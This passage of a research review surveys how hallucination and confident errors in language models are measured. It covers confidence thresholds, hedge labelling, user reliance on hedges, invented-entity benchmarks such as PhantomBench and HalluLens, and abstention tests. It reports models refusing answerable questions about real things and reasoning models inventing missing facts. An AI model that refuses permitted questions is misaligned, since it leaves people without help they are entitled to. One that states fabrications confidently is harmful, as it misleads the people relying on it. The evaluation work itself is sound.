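If a model answers every question on a test of invented entities, all its answers are wrong, so this area equals its mean confidence. Mean confidence therefore summarizes the curve but loses its shape. The area is 0.24 for D and 0.18 for E, so E does better on this average despite its ten near-certain falsehoods. The contribution of wrong answers to the Brier score is also an area, ∫₀¹ 2τ E(τ) dτ, which gives more weight to errors above high cut-offs. It is nearly equal for the two models, at 0.167 for D and 0.164 for E.

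A tester who needs a single cut-off can calculate it from the penalty for an error, L, as t = L/(1+L). But t applies to the real chance that an answer is right, while τ applies to the confidence number the model outputs, so the two match only if the model is well calibrated.

The method also works on prose if the tester first converts the wording into a number, as Tao and colleagues do. To build their examples, they asked a model for 50 sentences about each fact, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to declining to reply. Their scale therefore treats abstention as the most extreme form of hedging, whereas Lu and colleagues put hedging and abstention on opposite sides of the cutoff.

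### When every answer is "95% sure"

Cut-offs work poorly if a model states only a few different confidence levels. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions wrongly and writes 90% beside each wrong answer. Its confident-error rate is 30% at τ = 90% and zero at τ = 91%. Counting answers with "more than 90%" confidence instead of "at least 90%" would also lower the rate from 30% to zero, while moving the cut-off from 50% to 85% would not change it.

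Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models stated near-maximum confidence in their explanations, averaging 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. If the scale ended at 100%, more than 70% of the ratings must have been 80% or higher, so any cut-off up to 80% would have counted most of the explanations as confident. Newer models may spread their ratings more widely, but a tester can't assume this.

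Bunched confidence scores appear on a full curve as long flat stretches with sudden drops. If the published cut-off is close to a drop, the tester should say so, because a slight change in the prompt could move all the answers bunched there across the cut-off. If the model gives 95% confidence for every answer, no cut-off can separate its answers, and the tester will have to use another measure of confidence, such as agreement between repeated answers.

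### Fitting the threshold to the answers

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Adi Simhi and four colleagues chose their threshold from the data instead of picking a round number. They were looking for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it knows the right answer, and their procedure had three steps:

1. They kept questions that the model answered correctly when always choosing its most probable tokens, and again in five attempts with some randomness.
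2. They put each question into a different setting, for example as a request from a child with a big school project, and kept the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer.
3. They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer and checked whether it exceeded a threshold.

They repeated the last step with three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups.

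The threshold is the value t that makes the fewest misclassifications, if high certainty is supposed to indicate a correct answer:

T* = argmin over t of [ number of wrong answers with certainty above t + number of correct answers with certainty below t ]

For instance, suppose five wrong answers have certainties of 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and five correct ones have 35%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%. A threshold of 65% misclassifies only two of the ten, the wrong answer at 90% and the correct one at 35%, and no other threshold misclassifies fewer. At this threshold, one of the five wrong answers counts as highly certain.

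The best threshold depends on the ratio of correct to wrong answers. With ten times as many correct answers, spread the same way, a threshold of 65% would misclassify ten correct answers and one wrong one. The best threshold would fall to just above 30%, where it would misclassify three wrong answers and no correct ones. Three of the five wrong answers would then count as "highly certain", although none of them had changed. The researchers noticed this effect in their data, where correct answers far outnumbered wrong ones. They used equal numbers of each, which raised the threshold and made it harder to find the errors they were looking for.

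Between 10% and 40% of errors still exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For Mistral 7B in the child's setting, the threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of errors were above it. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. A fixed cut-off at 0.5 would have understated this difference. The researchers also plotted errors across the full range of certainty and found high-certainty errors at many thresholds, so their main finding doesn't depend on one choice of T*.

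A fitted threshold separates one model's right answers from its wrong ones as well as possible, which is useful for deciding which answers to withhold. But it doesn't mark the point at which a wrong answer would mislead a reader, and few people would call a probability of 0.51 "certain". Because each model has its own threshold, the shares of answers above it are not directly comparable between models.

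The first-token measure would also give the wrong confidence for the reply about John. The researchers skip common openers such as "The answer is" to reach the answer, but they don't skip "I". They would therefore have recorded the probability that the model began with "I" instead of its confidence in "John". This hardly matters for the brief answers they collected, but it would matter in ordinary conversation.

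### Who decides whether a reply is hedged

A program that looks for set phrases takes little compute, and anyone can inspect and rerun it. Lu and colleagues wrote one to check Gemini's labels. It labels a reply as a refusal if the reply contains a phrase such as "I do not have information", and as a hallucination otherwise. On 24,000 replies, it agreed with Gemini 96.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

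The published error rates imply that in about three-quarters of the remaining disagreements, Gemini labeled the reply a refusal and the program did not, presumably because the model had refused in words that weren't on the list. In the rest, roughly 200 replies, the program matched a refusal phrase but Gemini identified a specific claim. An example would be "I do not have information about him, but his name might be John." Such replies make up less than 1% of the total, but they are the ones that the rules for hedging classify differently.

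Gemini's labels also matched a person's on all 200 replies in a random sample. Most of these replies were short phrases or clear refusals, which are easy to classify. The sample may have contained few hedged guesses or none, so it provides little evidence that Gemini labels them correctly. The researchers selected another 120 replies, about real things, to include ambiguous and changeable facts. The judge had to label each reply as correct, a refusal or a hallucination, and it agreed with people on 83% of them.

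Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. In Sadi and colleagues' study, two members of the team labelled replies for correctness and agreed with a kappa of 0.85. But both had marked replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to—could you provide more context?" as incorrect answers, when under the written rules they were abstentions. The team found this only when they checked the labels against the rules, and they changed 247 labels. The data had contained almost no abstentions before the change, but afterwards they made up 33.7% of the replies to questions with a missing detail.

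The same check shows how a phrase list would have miscounted abstentions. The team reviewed 468 replies that contained the language of a refusal or a request for clarification. In 221 of these (47%), the model also gave an answer. A program that counted every match as an abstention would have missed all the wrong answers among them.

The raters found it harder to judge how much doubt a reply expressed than whether it was correct. Their agreement on the three levels of doubt was only 0.50 (kappa) at first, but rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the replies again. This suggests that they had settled on a convention, which ordinary readers may not share.

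None of these methods deals well with a reply that hedges one claim and asserts another, such as "The strike began in March 1921, though I'm not sure how many miners took part." A method that uses a phrase list would mark the whole reply as hedged because it contains "I'm not sure", so if the date is false, it isn't counted as a confident error. A judge with Lu and colleagues' instructions would catch the false date, but only because it ignores hedges. To get both claims right, a judge has to split the reply into claims and assess the wording of each. On a test with short answers, it can save effort by looking only at the words attached to the requested fact. The validation sample needs a good number of these mixed replies, and a random sample may contain hardly any.

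### What readers do with a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a game about obscure capital cities to test how people respond to hedges. In the first version, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or a plain statement. When it was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Rathi and colleagues later based a similar test in several languages on this game.

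Like Rathi and colleagues' results, this supports counting plain statements as confident. In the game, people also varied widely in whether they relied on openings that mixed certainty and doubt. A tester who classes all such openings as confident, or all as not confident, will misjudge many readers' reactions to them.

In three further versions, each with 25 new people, participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When Marvin was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong, people made the better choice in 97% of rounds. In each of the other two versions, the wording didn't match the answer's correctness for five of the first 20 questions, after which the wording was reliable again.

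| Mismatch in the early rounds | Good choices in the mismatched rounds | Good choices once the wording was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic but wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged but right | 66% | 98% |

Five unnecessary hedges did more damage at the time than five confident errors, but only the errors had a lasting effect, from which people never fully recovered. After the errors, people also began to rely on hedged answers more often than people in the first version had (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer in their game was wrong. A confident falsehood can therefore make later warnings less effective, which is a reason to count it separately, apart from the harm it does by itself.

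The game probably overstates how well hedges protect people, because looking up an answer took no time, half of Marvin's answers were wrong, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants.

Wording can also help people judge longer answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment with 81 people in which a model's explanations were rewritten to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence in the answers matched the model's accuracy more closely than with the original explanations, and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

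A model's stated confidence can warn readers only if it is sometimes low, and showing it may instead make them more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment, completed by 1,364 people, in which some saw only a model's answer and others also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the answer alone raised people's accuracy from 63% to 69% and their confidence from 67% to 78%. Seeing the model's confidence as well raised accuracy from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%. This left them overconfident by about 15 points, compared with 9 for those who saw only the answer.

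The position of the warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared displays that marked uncertainty in the whole output, in individual tokens, and in relations. The whole-output display, which is the closest to saying "I am not sure, but", lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, while marking tokens did not. The display that reduced outside checking was the one that marked relations. A general warning may therefore make people less sure without making them less likely to check, although lower confidence alone doesn't correct an error.

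### Missed harms and punished guesses

A strict cut-off misses falsehoods that sound mild but still lead people to act. "Those two medicines are likely fine together" has no emphatic words, and a model might give it 75% confidence. It would not count at an 80% cut-off, yet a patient could easily take it as permission to combine them. Model D in the table above has ten errors at 75% confidence, which all count at a 70% cut-off but not at 80%.

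If the threshold for counting an answer as confident is too low, a benchmark will penalize useful guesses. When a car won't start, for example, "It might be the battery, but I'm not sure" gives the owner something to check in a few minutes. If the benchmark counts that answer as a hallucination when the battery isn't the problem, hedging doesn't improve the model's score, so developers have a reason to train models either to withhold the guess or to state it as fact.

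Training may already discourage hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people seem to prefer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human judgements used to train it, hedges appeared slightly more often in the replies people rejected than in those they chose (5.0% against 4.5%). The results are from 2023, and companies may have changed their methods since, but a loose standard for what counts as confident would also discourage hedging.

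A compromise is to count a hedged error as a fraction w of an unhedged one:

(unhedged errors + w × hedged errors) / n

User studies can give a rough estimate of w if harm is proportional to how often people rely on a false answer. In the game with Marvin, people relied on hedged openings about a ninth as often as on plain ones, so w would be about 0.11. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging every wrong turn cut acceptance from 59% to 34%, which makes w about 0.58. The model from the start gave 20 unhedged and 10 hedged wrong answers to 100 questions. Its weighted rate is 21% with the first value of w and 26% with the second, compared with 20% if hedged errors don't count and 30% if they count in full.

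No single value of w will suit every test, because how much a hedge protects readers depends on how easily they can check the answer and what happens if they don't. If testers publish hedged and unhedged errors separately, people who know the stakes can choose w themselves.

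## What questions about invented things reveal

To count confident falsehoods, a tester has to know which answers are false, and questions about real things require an answer key. *KGHaluBench* asks for short overviews of real people and things, so it needs a large database of facts and two automatic checks, which agreed with people's judgements 79% and 88% of the time. When a question is about an invented entity, such as the Dock Hill miners' strike, the grader only has to decide whether the reply treats the entity as real.

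A program can write thousands of questions about invented things, but researchers disagree about what the results predict. A model that answers "I haven't heard of it" when asked about an invented painting may still make up details about a real but obscure one.

### How PhantomBench makes and grades its questions

Jung and Gonen's benchmark has 62,411 invented names. About 37,000 are terms, meaning general concepts from medicine, science or law. The rest are entities, such as particular events, places or creative works.

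To invent a term, the researchers replace half the words in a real one, such as "nuclear chemistry". The new word can come from another real term or from blending two words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which gives "entermolecule chemistry". To invent an entity, they sort the phrases in real names by frequency and join a common one, such as "Methods in", to a rarer one, such as "Intelligent Human". They then search Dolma for each name in four styles of capitalization and discard any that appear.

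Like "Battle for Wagner", other names that passed this search still refer to something real. If a model places the "Ava Tropical depression" in Madagascar, its answer may well describe Cyclone Ava, which struck there in January 2018, but the grading counts it as a hallucination. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so "a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading of "levamisole dermatitis" even if nobody uses the term.

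The questions come from templates. Some ask whether the thing exists, and others presuppose that it does by asking what it means, when it began or where it happened. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each reply rᵢ and decides only whether it is an abstention. For N questions, the hallucination rate is

(1/N) Σ 1[rᵢ is not an abstention]

The judge is instructed to count an answer with sufficient caveats as an abstention, so "I'm not certain, but I think it was in 1921" may or may not count as one. The rate is therefore closer to a confident-error rate over all questions than to a count of every fabrication.

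Four people labelled 120 replies to validate the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each person, a statistical test compared how well that person and the judge agreed with the other three people, with an allowance for the judge because it is cheaper than a human. The judge passed all four comparisons. But 120 replies are too few to show whether it grades every model by the same standard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers.

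### Asking whether something exists and asking about it

Across six widely used open models and the full set of names, the hallucination rate averaged 16% for questions about existence, 22% for dates, 29% for places and 33% for meanings. On an existence question, a hallucination means the model said the thing was real. The table gives the rates for four models on a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

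| Model | Names | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terms | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| | Entities | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Terms | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| | Entities | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Terms | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| | Entities | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | Terms | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
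| | Entities | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro explained the meaning of 35.0% of the invented terms but affirmed the existence of only 2.8%. So for at least 32% of the terms, it declined to call the term real in one reply but explained it in another. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes that its subject exists. This matters in ordinary use because people seldom ask whether a thing is real before they ask about it; someone who has misheard the name of a medicine, for example, will ask what it treats.

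Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, though. "When did this term first emerge?" assumes that the term exists just as much as "What does it mean?" does, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a date for only 2.3% of the terms. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer. They found that other open-ended questions, about a term's etymology, uses or relation to other concepts, also had higher rates than questions about dates and places. When a term is assembled from real words, as "levamisole dermatitis" is, those words also nearly define it.

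Gemini 2.5 Pro said invented events and works were real about as often as it described them, so asking it first whether something exists would be a good safeguard for terms but a poor one for events. Asking whether something exists also suggests that it might not. A model that tends to answer "no" to questions like "Is this a real event?" would do well on invented names without recognizing that any were invented.

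Other research gives some idea of how a model could fail to act on its own doubt. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before they wrote the first word of a reply. They took the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model is about to answer, and the sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

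The difference tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models contained some information about which questions were answerable. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, about 5% of its components in the median case. Components that favor answering act in the earlier layers. Those that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers trained a small program to read these components and decide whether to abstain, its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

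They used questions that had no known answer or lacked a needed passage, rather than questions about invented names. If the same mechanism operates in PhantomBench, a question that presupposes a thing's existence might add to the early push towards answering. Nobody has shown this yet, but applying the same analysis to the existence and meaning questions would test it directly.

### Reasoning, size and specialist training

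Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, hallucinate more than other models. GPT-OSS 20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had high hallucination rates when the question presupposed that the invented thing existed, but Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had higher rates than either. Jung and Gonen also compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning.

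More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS. When the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to medium, its fabrication rate fell from 55% to 41% on the meanings of terms and from 73% to 44% on places. However, at the medium setting the model often reached its length limit before answering, and these figures leave out the unfinished replies. It finished 80% of the questions about meaning. Even if every missing reply had been a fabrication, the rate would have been about 53%, so the improvement is probably real. It finished only 25% of the questions about places, too few to support any conclusion.

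*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, using short questions about invented and obscure things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on how the developer trained the model to use it.

Larger models were not reliably better either. When Jung and Gonen asked where invented entities were or took place, the rate for Qwen 3 models fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it rose from 4% at 8 billion to 36% at 70 billion. Part of the rise could come from how the names are made, because a larger model stores information about more real storms and drugs and can connect more of the invented names with something real.

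Specialist training had no consistent effect. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, had a rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal model, on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

Nearly all the models in PhantomBench date from 2024 or 2025. Those in HalluHard are newer, released from August to December 2025, but neither set includes a model from 2026. The percentages apply to those older models and aren't estimates for current ones.

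### False claims inside abstentions

A model can decline to describe an invented event and still make something up in the same reply. In one question, Jung and Gonen asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened. Qwen 3 8B rightly answered that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, but then added that a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017, which also seems to be made up.

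Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related matters, and 11 of those 23 contained false claims. That is 17.2% of the abstentions they read, but because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%.

The main hallucination rate doesn't count false claims made in abstentions. Qwen 2.5 7B looks reliable, with an average rate of 9% over the full benchmark. If 17% of its abstentions also contained false claims, about 25% of its replies would contain a fabrication. The 17% figure comes from 64 replies by several models, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a model with a low rate on invented names can still fabricate a good deal.

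These errors are also harder to count. Questions about invented things normally need no answer key, but if the model changes the subject to a derailment in Atlanta, its claim might be true, so somebody has to look it up.

### Two ways to invent a name

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model accepts a nonexistent thing as real. It defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the model has been given, and uses invented names because no training data should cover them.

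The researchers made the names in two ways. For the mixed set, they swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make names such as "Penapis lusitanica", an invented animal, and checked the results against databases. For the generated set, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, then searched the web for each name. Because models often recognize names that they made up themselves, two models proposed names and a third combined them. The table shows how often some of the 13 models treated the invented things as real.

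| Model | Mixed names | Generated names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

Every model did worse on the mixed names, with an average of 58% compared with 24% on the generated names. (The paper's discussion describes the generated names as having the higher rates, but the figures clearly show the opposite.) The two sets differ in subject as well as method, so this doesn't prove that mixing makes a name more convincing. It does show that how often models fall for invented things depends on which names are tested. Switching from the generated names to the mixed ones more than triples GPT-4o's rate.

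Among the Llama 3.1 models, the one with 70 billion parameters did worse than the one with 8 billion on both sets, but the largest did best. As in PhantomBench, testing only two sizes could suggest that larger models do better or that they do worse, depending on which two were chosen.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without distinguishing invented things from real ones. Gemma 2 models refused to answer questions about invented medicines, but they refused questions about real medicines too. Some hedged replies still treat the invented thing as real. A Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently say. It was cautious only about further details and stated the plant's existence and origin as fact.

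### Invented things and obscure real ones

Real users ask about obscure real things far more often than about invented ones, so the value of these tests depends on whether a model's behavior on invented things predicts its behavior on obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen argue that it does. They measured how often models abstained on invented names and on rare real ones, which appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across eight models, four kinds of question, and both terms and entities, the 64 pairs of abstention rates had a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between invented names and common real ones, which appear at least 500 times, was only 0.322.

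The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, such as by saying they were uncertain or asking for context. When they abstained on common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give the particular detail. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones, which are much harder to collect and grade.

Fan and colleagues found a large difference between how models answer questions about invented things and about obscure real ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but to give false answers about the real ones. The experiment had 350 short questions in five fields, with separate sets of invented and obscure real items in art and research. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

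They suggest that an obscure real thing leaves some traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but not correct. An invented thing leaves no consistent traces, so the model has less to base a guess on. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the result under the heading that niche knowledge is where models fail most. That is a broad claim to base on 100 questions about obscure items in two fields and 100 about invented items for comparison.

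Both results can hold because a correlation doesn't compare levels. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names, and on 50%, 30% and 10% of rare real ones. The correlation is 1, yet every model answers 40 percentage points more often when the name is real. Jung and Gonen's result means that a model or question with more abstention on invented names tends to have more on rare real names too, but a model that is safe on invented names can still be unsafe on rare real ones.

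The studies also define obscurity differently. A name with 15 matches or fewer in more than two trillion tokens is almost as unfamiliar as an invented one. But a paper with six citations may appear in many catalogues and reference lists, so a model could know its title well without knowing its DOI, the code that identifies it online. If false answers are most common for slightly familiar things, the worst cases could be names with between 15 and 500 matches, which Jung and Gonen's comparison leaves out.

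They also measured only abstention on the rare names. An answer about a rare real thing may be correct, so answering more often isn't necessarily a fault. Fan and colleagues recorded both false answers and abstentions, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

The style of the invented names could matter too. Fan and colleagues asked about "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by "Aisha K. Belmonte", which sounds like a fantasy novel, and a model may reject such names more easily than a recombined Latin one. A model may also be more likely to guess on some questions than on others. Fan and colleagues say they used the same question templates for invented and real items, so that only the type of knowledge varied, but their published examples ask for the dimensions of a real artwork and the gallery that represents an invented artist's work.

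Bang and colleagues looked for a similar effect by placing invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, fairly often or very often. They say models hallucinate more about places in the middle group because models are least sure of what they know about those places. But they also report that the models accepted invented things least often for that group, which means they hallucinated less. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the finding can't support Fan and colleagues' explanation.

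A single experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would ask the same models the same questions about names with zero, a few, a few dozen, a few hundred and many thousands of matches, and grade every answer for truth. If confident errors rose and then fell as names became more familiar, both groups would be right about their own part of the range. If confident errors were highest for names with no matches, Fan and colleagues' result would more likely come from their choice of items.

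For now, a high rate of confident answers about invented names is a clear warning, because the model is describing things it cannot know about. A low rate is weaker evidence that a model is reliable. The leading models in Münch and colleagues' test almost never claimed to know about invented bacteria, but that doesn't show how accurately they would describe a real, little-studied species.

### Names that turn out to exist

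Researchers can't prove that a name is absent from a model's training data unless they have the data. OLMo-7B is the only model in PhantomBench trained on the version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched. That version stops in 2023, so searching it can't rule out that something got the name later.

Even when researchers can search a model's training data, the names they invent may already appear in it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checked made-up names against The Pile, the dataset used to train the models it tested. Real names typically appeared hundreds of times or more. For some kinds of fact, the median made-up name appeared twice, so at least half of those names were already in the data, although a few chance matches may teach a model nothing.

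Other checks also have gaps. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a program generated names of cities, countries, drugs and diseases from the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers compared the names with specialist databases and searched the web for them, but couldn't guarantee that every name was absent from the models' training data. Bang and colleagues compared their invented animals and plants with a database of about 145,000 records, but biologists have named well over a million species, so a recombined name could belong to a real species missing from the database.

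Names that language models invent carry an additional risk, because the models tend to reuse them. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Gemini often names fictional characters Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova, while GPT models often use Elara Voss. These names now appear on websites that present them as university staff or satisfied customers. A later model that describes Elara Voss as a researcher may be repeating a fabrication from its training data. The description would still be false, but it would not be a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition, because it agrees with the training data.

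Web search also changes the test. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before answering, and that finding nothing helps them abstain. They point out that a model may still answer falsely about a rare real name when a search returns a few results, that search works less well in languages other than English, and that privacy or security rules can forbid it. A search that finds nothing can also lead a model to reject something real.

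Results from HalluHard's main test, in which models had to cite sources for their answers to research questions, suggest that search helps models more with checking whether something exists than with getting its details right. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a missing or incorrect source fell from 28% to 6%, but the share not supported by the cited source fell only from 74% to 52%. A search tool could therefore nearly eliminate errors about invented things while leaving many errors about obscure real ones.

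Publishing a list of invented names can also spoil the test, because later models may train on it and learn that the Dock Hill strike never happened. Their scores would improve without them getting any better at recognizing other inventions. Bang and colleagues create new names each time they run their test, and found that the models ranked much the same across three sets. Jung and Gonen also offer their method as a way to keep producing new names. New names prevent a model from memorizing the list, but a developer could still train it to reject anything that looks like a recombined name. To detect that, a tester would need to include real names that look just as odd.

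## How abstentions are scored and what caution costs

A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would make no confident errors and would be useless. Any change that makes a model abstain more often will tend to reduce its errors, even if the model gets no better at separating the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. A confident-error rate therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how often the model abstains when it should have answered.

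### Abstaining on the right questions

Suppose a tester gives three models 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| G | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| H | 80% | 10% | 70 |

H is by far the most useful model because most of its abstentions are on questions that nobody could answer, even though it looks worst on the unanswerable questions alone, where F looks best. H has the highest *selectivity*, meaning that it abstains on what it cannot know while still answering what it can. A simple measure of selectivity is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. This difference is zero for any model that abstains equally often on both, whether it abstains always, never or at random.

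Abstaining on an answerable question isn't necessarily a mistake. If H abstained on ten questions because it didn't know the answers, those abstentions were correct. A tester can check whether abstentions were mistakes by using questions so easy that any model should know the answers, or by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right. Kalai and colleagues in effect used the second method when they told GPT-5-mini to guess. Its accuracy was low on the questions it had previously declined, so abstaining had lost it few correct answers. Moon's small models, by contrast, declined many questions that they could probably have answered correctly.

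Jung and Gonen asked eight models about invented names and common real ones, then plotted each model's two abstention rates against each other. Many of the models abstained often on the invented names and rarely on the real ones, which is the desired pattern. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on the invented names, also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that these models' good results may come partly from a general tendency to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 7.3% of the questions in the full benchmark, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, and some of that gap may reflect reluctance to answer instead of recognition that the names were invented.

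The comparison probably overstates how often caution makes models withhold useful answers. Some question templates don't suit every name. Many diseases, for example, have no known place of discovery, so a model shouldn't be penalized for declining to say where they were discovered. Jung and Gonen suggest that models often abstain on common names because the detail doesn't apply or can't be inferred reliably. The plot also shows only whether the models answered, so a model could appear perfectly selective even if all its answers about real names were false.

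### Unanswerable questions and training to reason

AbstentionBench has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones. Besides questions with unknown answers or missing details, Kirichenko and colleagues include questions that rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Their main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. To check for excessive caution, they also compute *precision*, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and a combination of the two called F1:

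F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of questions as well as on the model. The table gives F1 for F, G and H on the original 200 questions and on a test with nine times as many unanswerable questions. Each model abstains on each kind of question at the same rate in both columns.

| Model | 100 unanswerable, 100 answerable | 900 unanswerable, 100 answerable |
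|---|---|---|
| F | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| G | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| H | 0.84 | 0.88 |

With more unanswerable questions, the order reverses: the model that always abstains comes first, and its precision rises from 50% to 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because they found precision was generally high, but high precision is reassuring only if the test includes enough answerable questions. Three of their mathematics and science datasets do, because the researchers kept each original question and made an unanswerable copy by deleting all but the last sentence or so, which asks for the answer.

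The models' recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on one medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, but training a model to reason made it abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, a fairer test than comparing unrelated models. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where one of the reasoning models, s1.1, had become more accurate. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often made one up.

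Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, concludes that the models have some internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to express it by abstaining. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models contain information about answerability that they don't fully use.

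Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward makes models abstain less. They tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example replies and from people's preferences, but it fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Like an accuracy benchmark, that stage gives a model no reason to abstain, so the result is some of the more direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' claim that scoring that ignores abstention encourages guessing.

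This evidence comes from a few models released in 2024 and early 2025. The judge that decided whether a reply was an abstention, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample, and it may have made more mistakes on some models than others. Fan and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, so reasoning doesn't have to make models less cautious. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a simple instruction describing when to abstain, recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt, though, that the instruction improves a model's ability to reason about uncertainty.

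### AA-Omniscience's four grades

AA-Omniscience measures caution on questions that have good answers, whereas AbstentionBench mainly uses questions that don't. Jackson and colleagues at the company Artificial Analysis designed it to test whether models can recall specialist facts and admit when they can't. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote, revised and filtered the questions using authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this might favor models from the same family.

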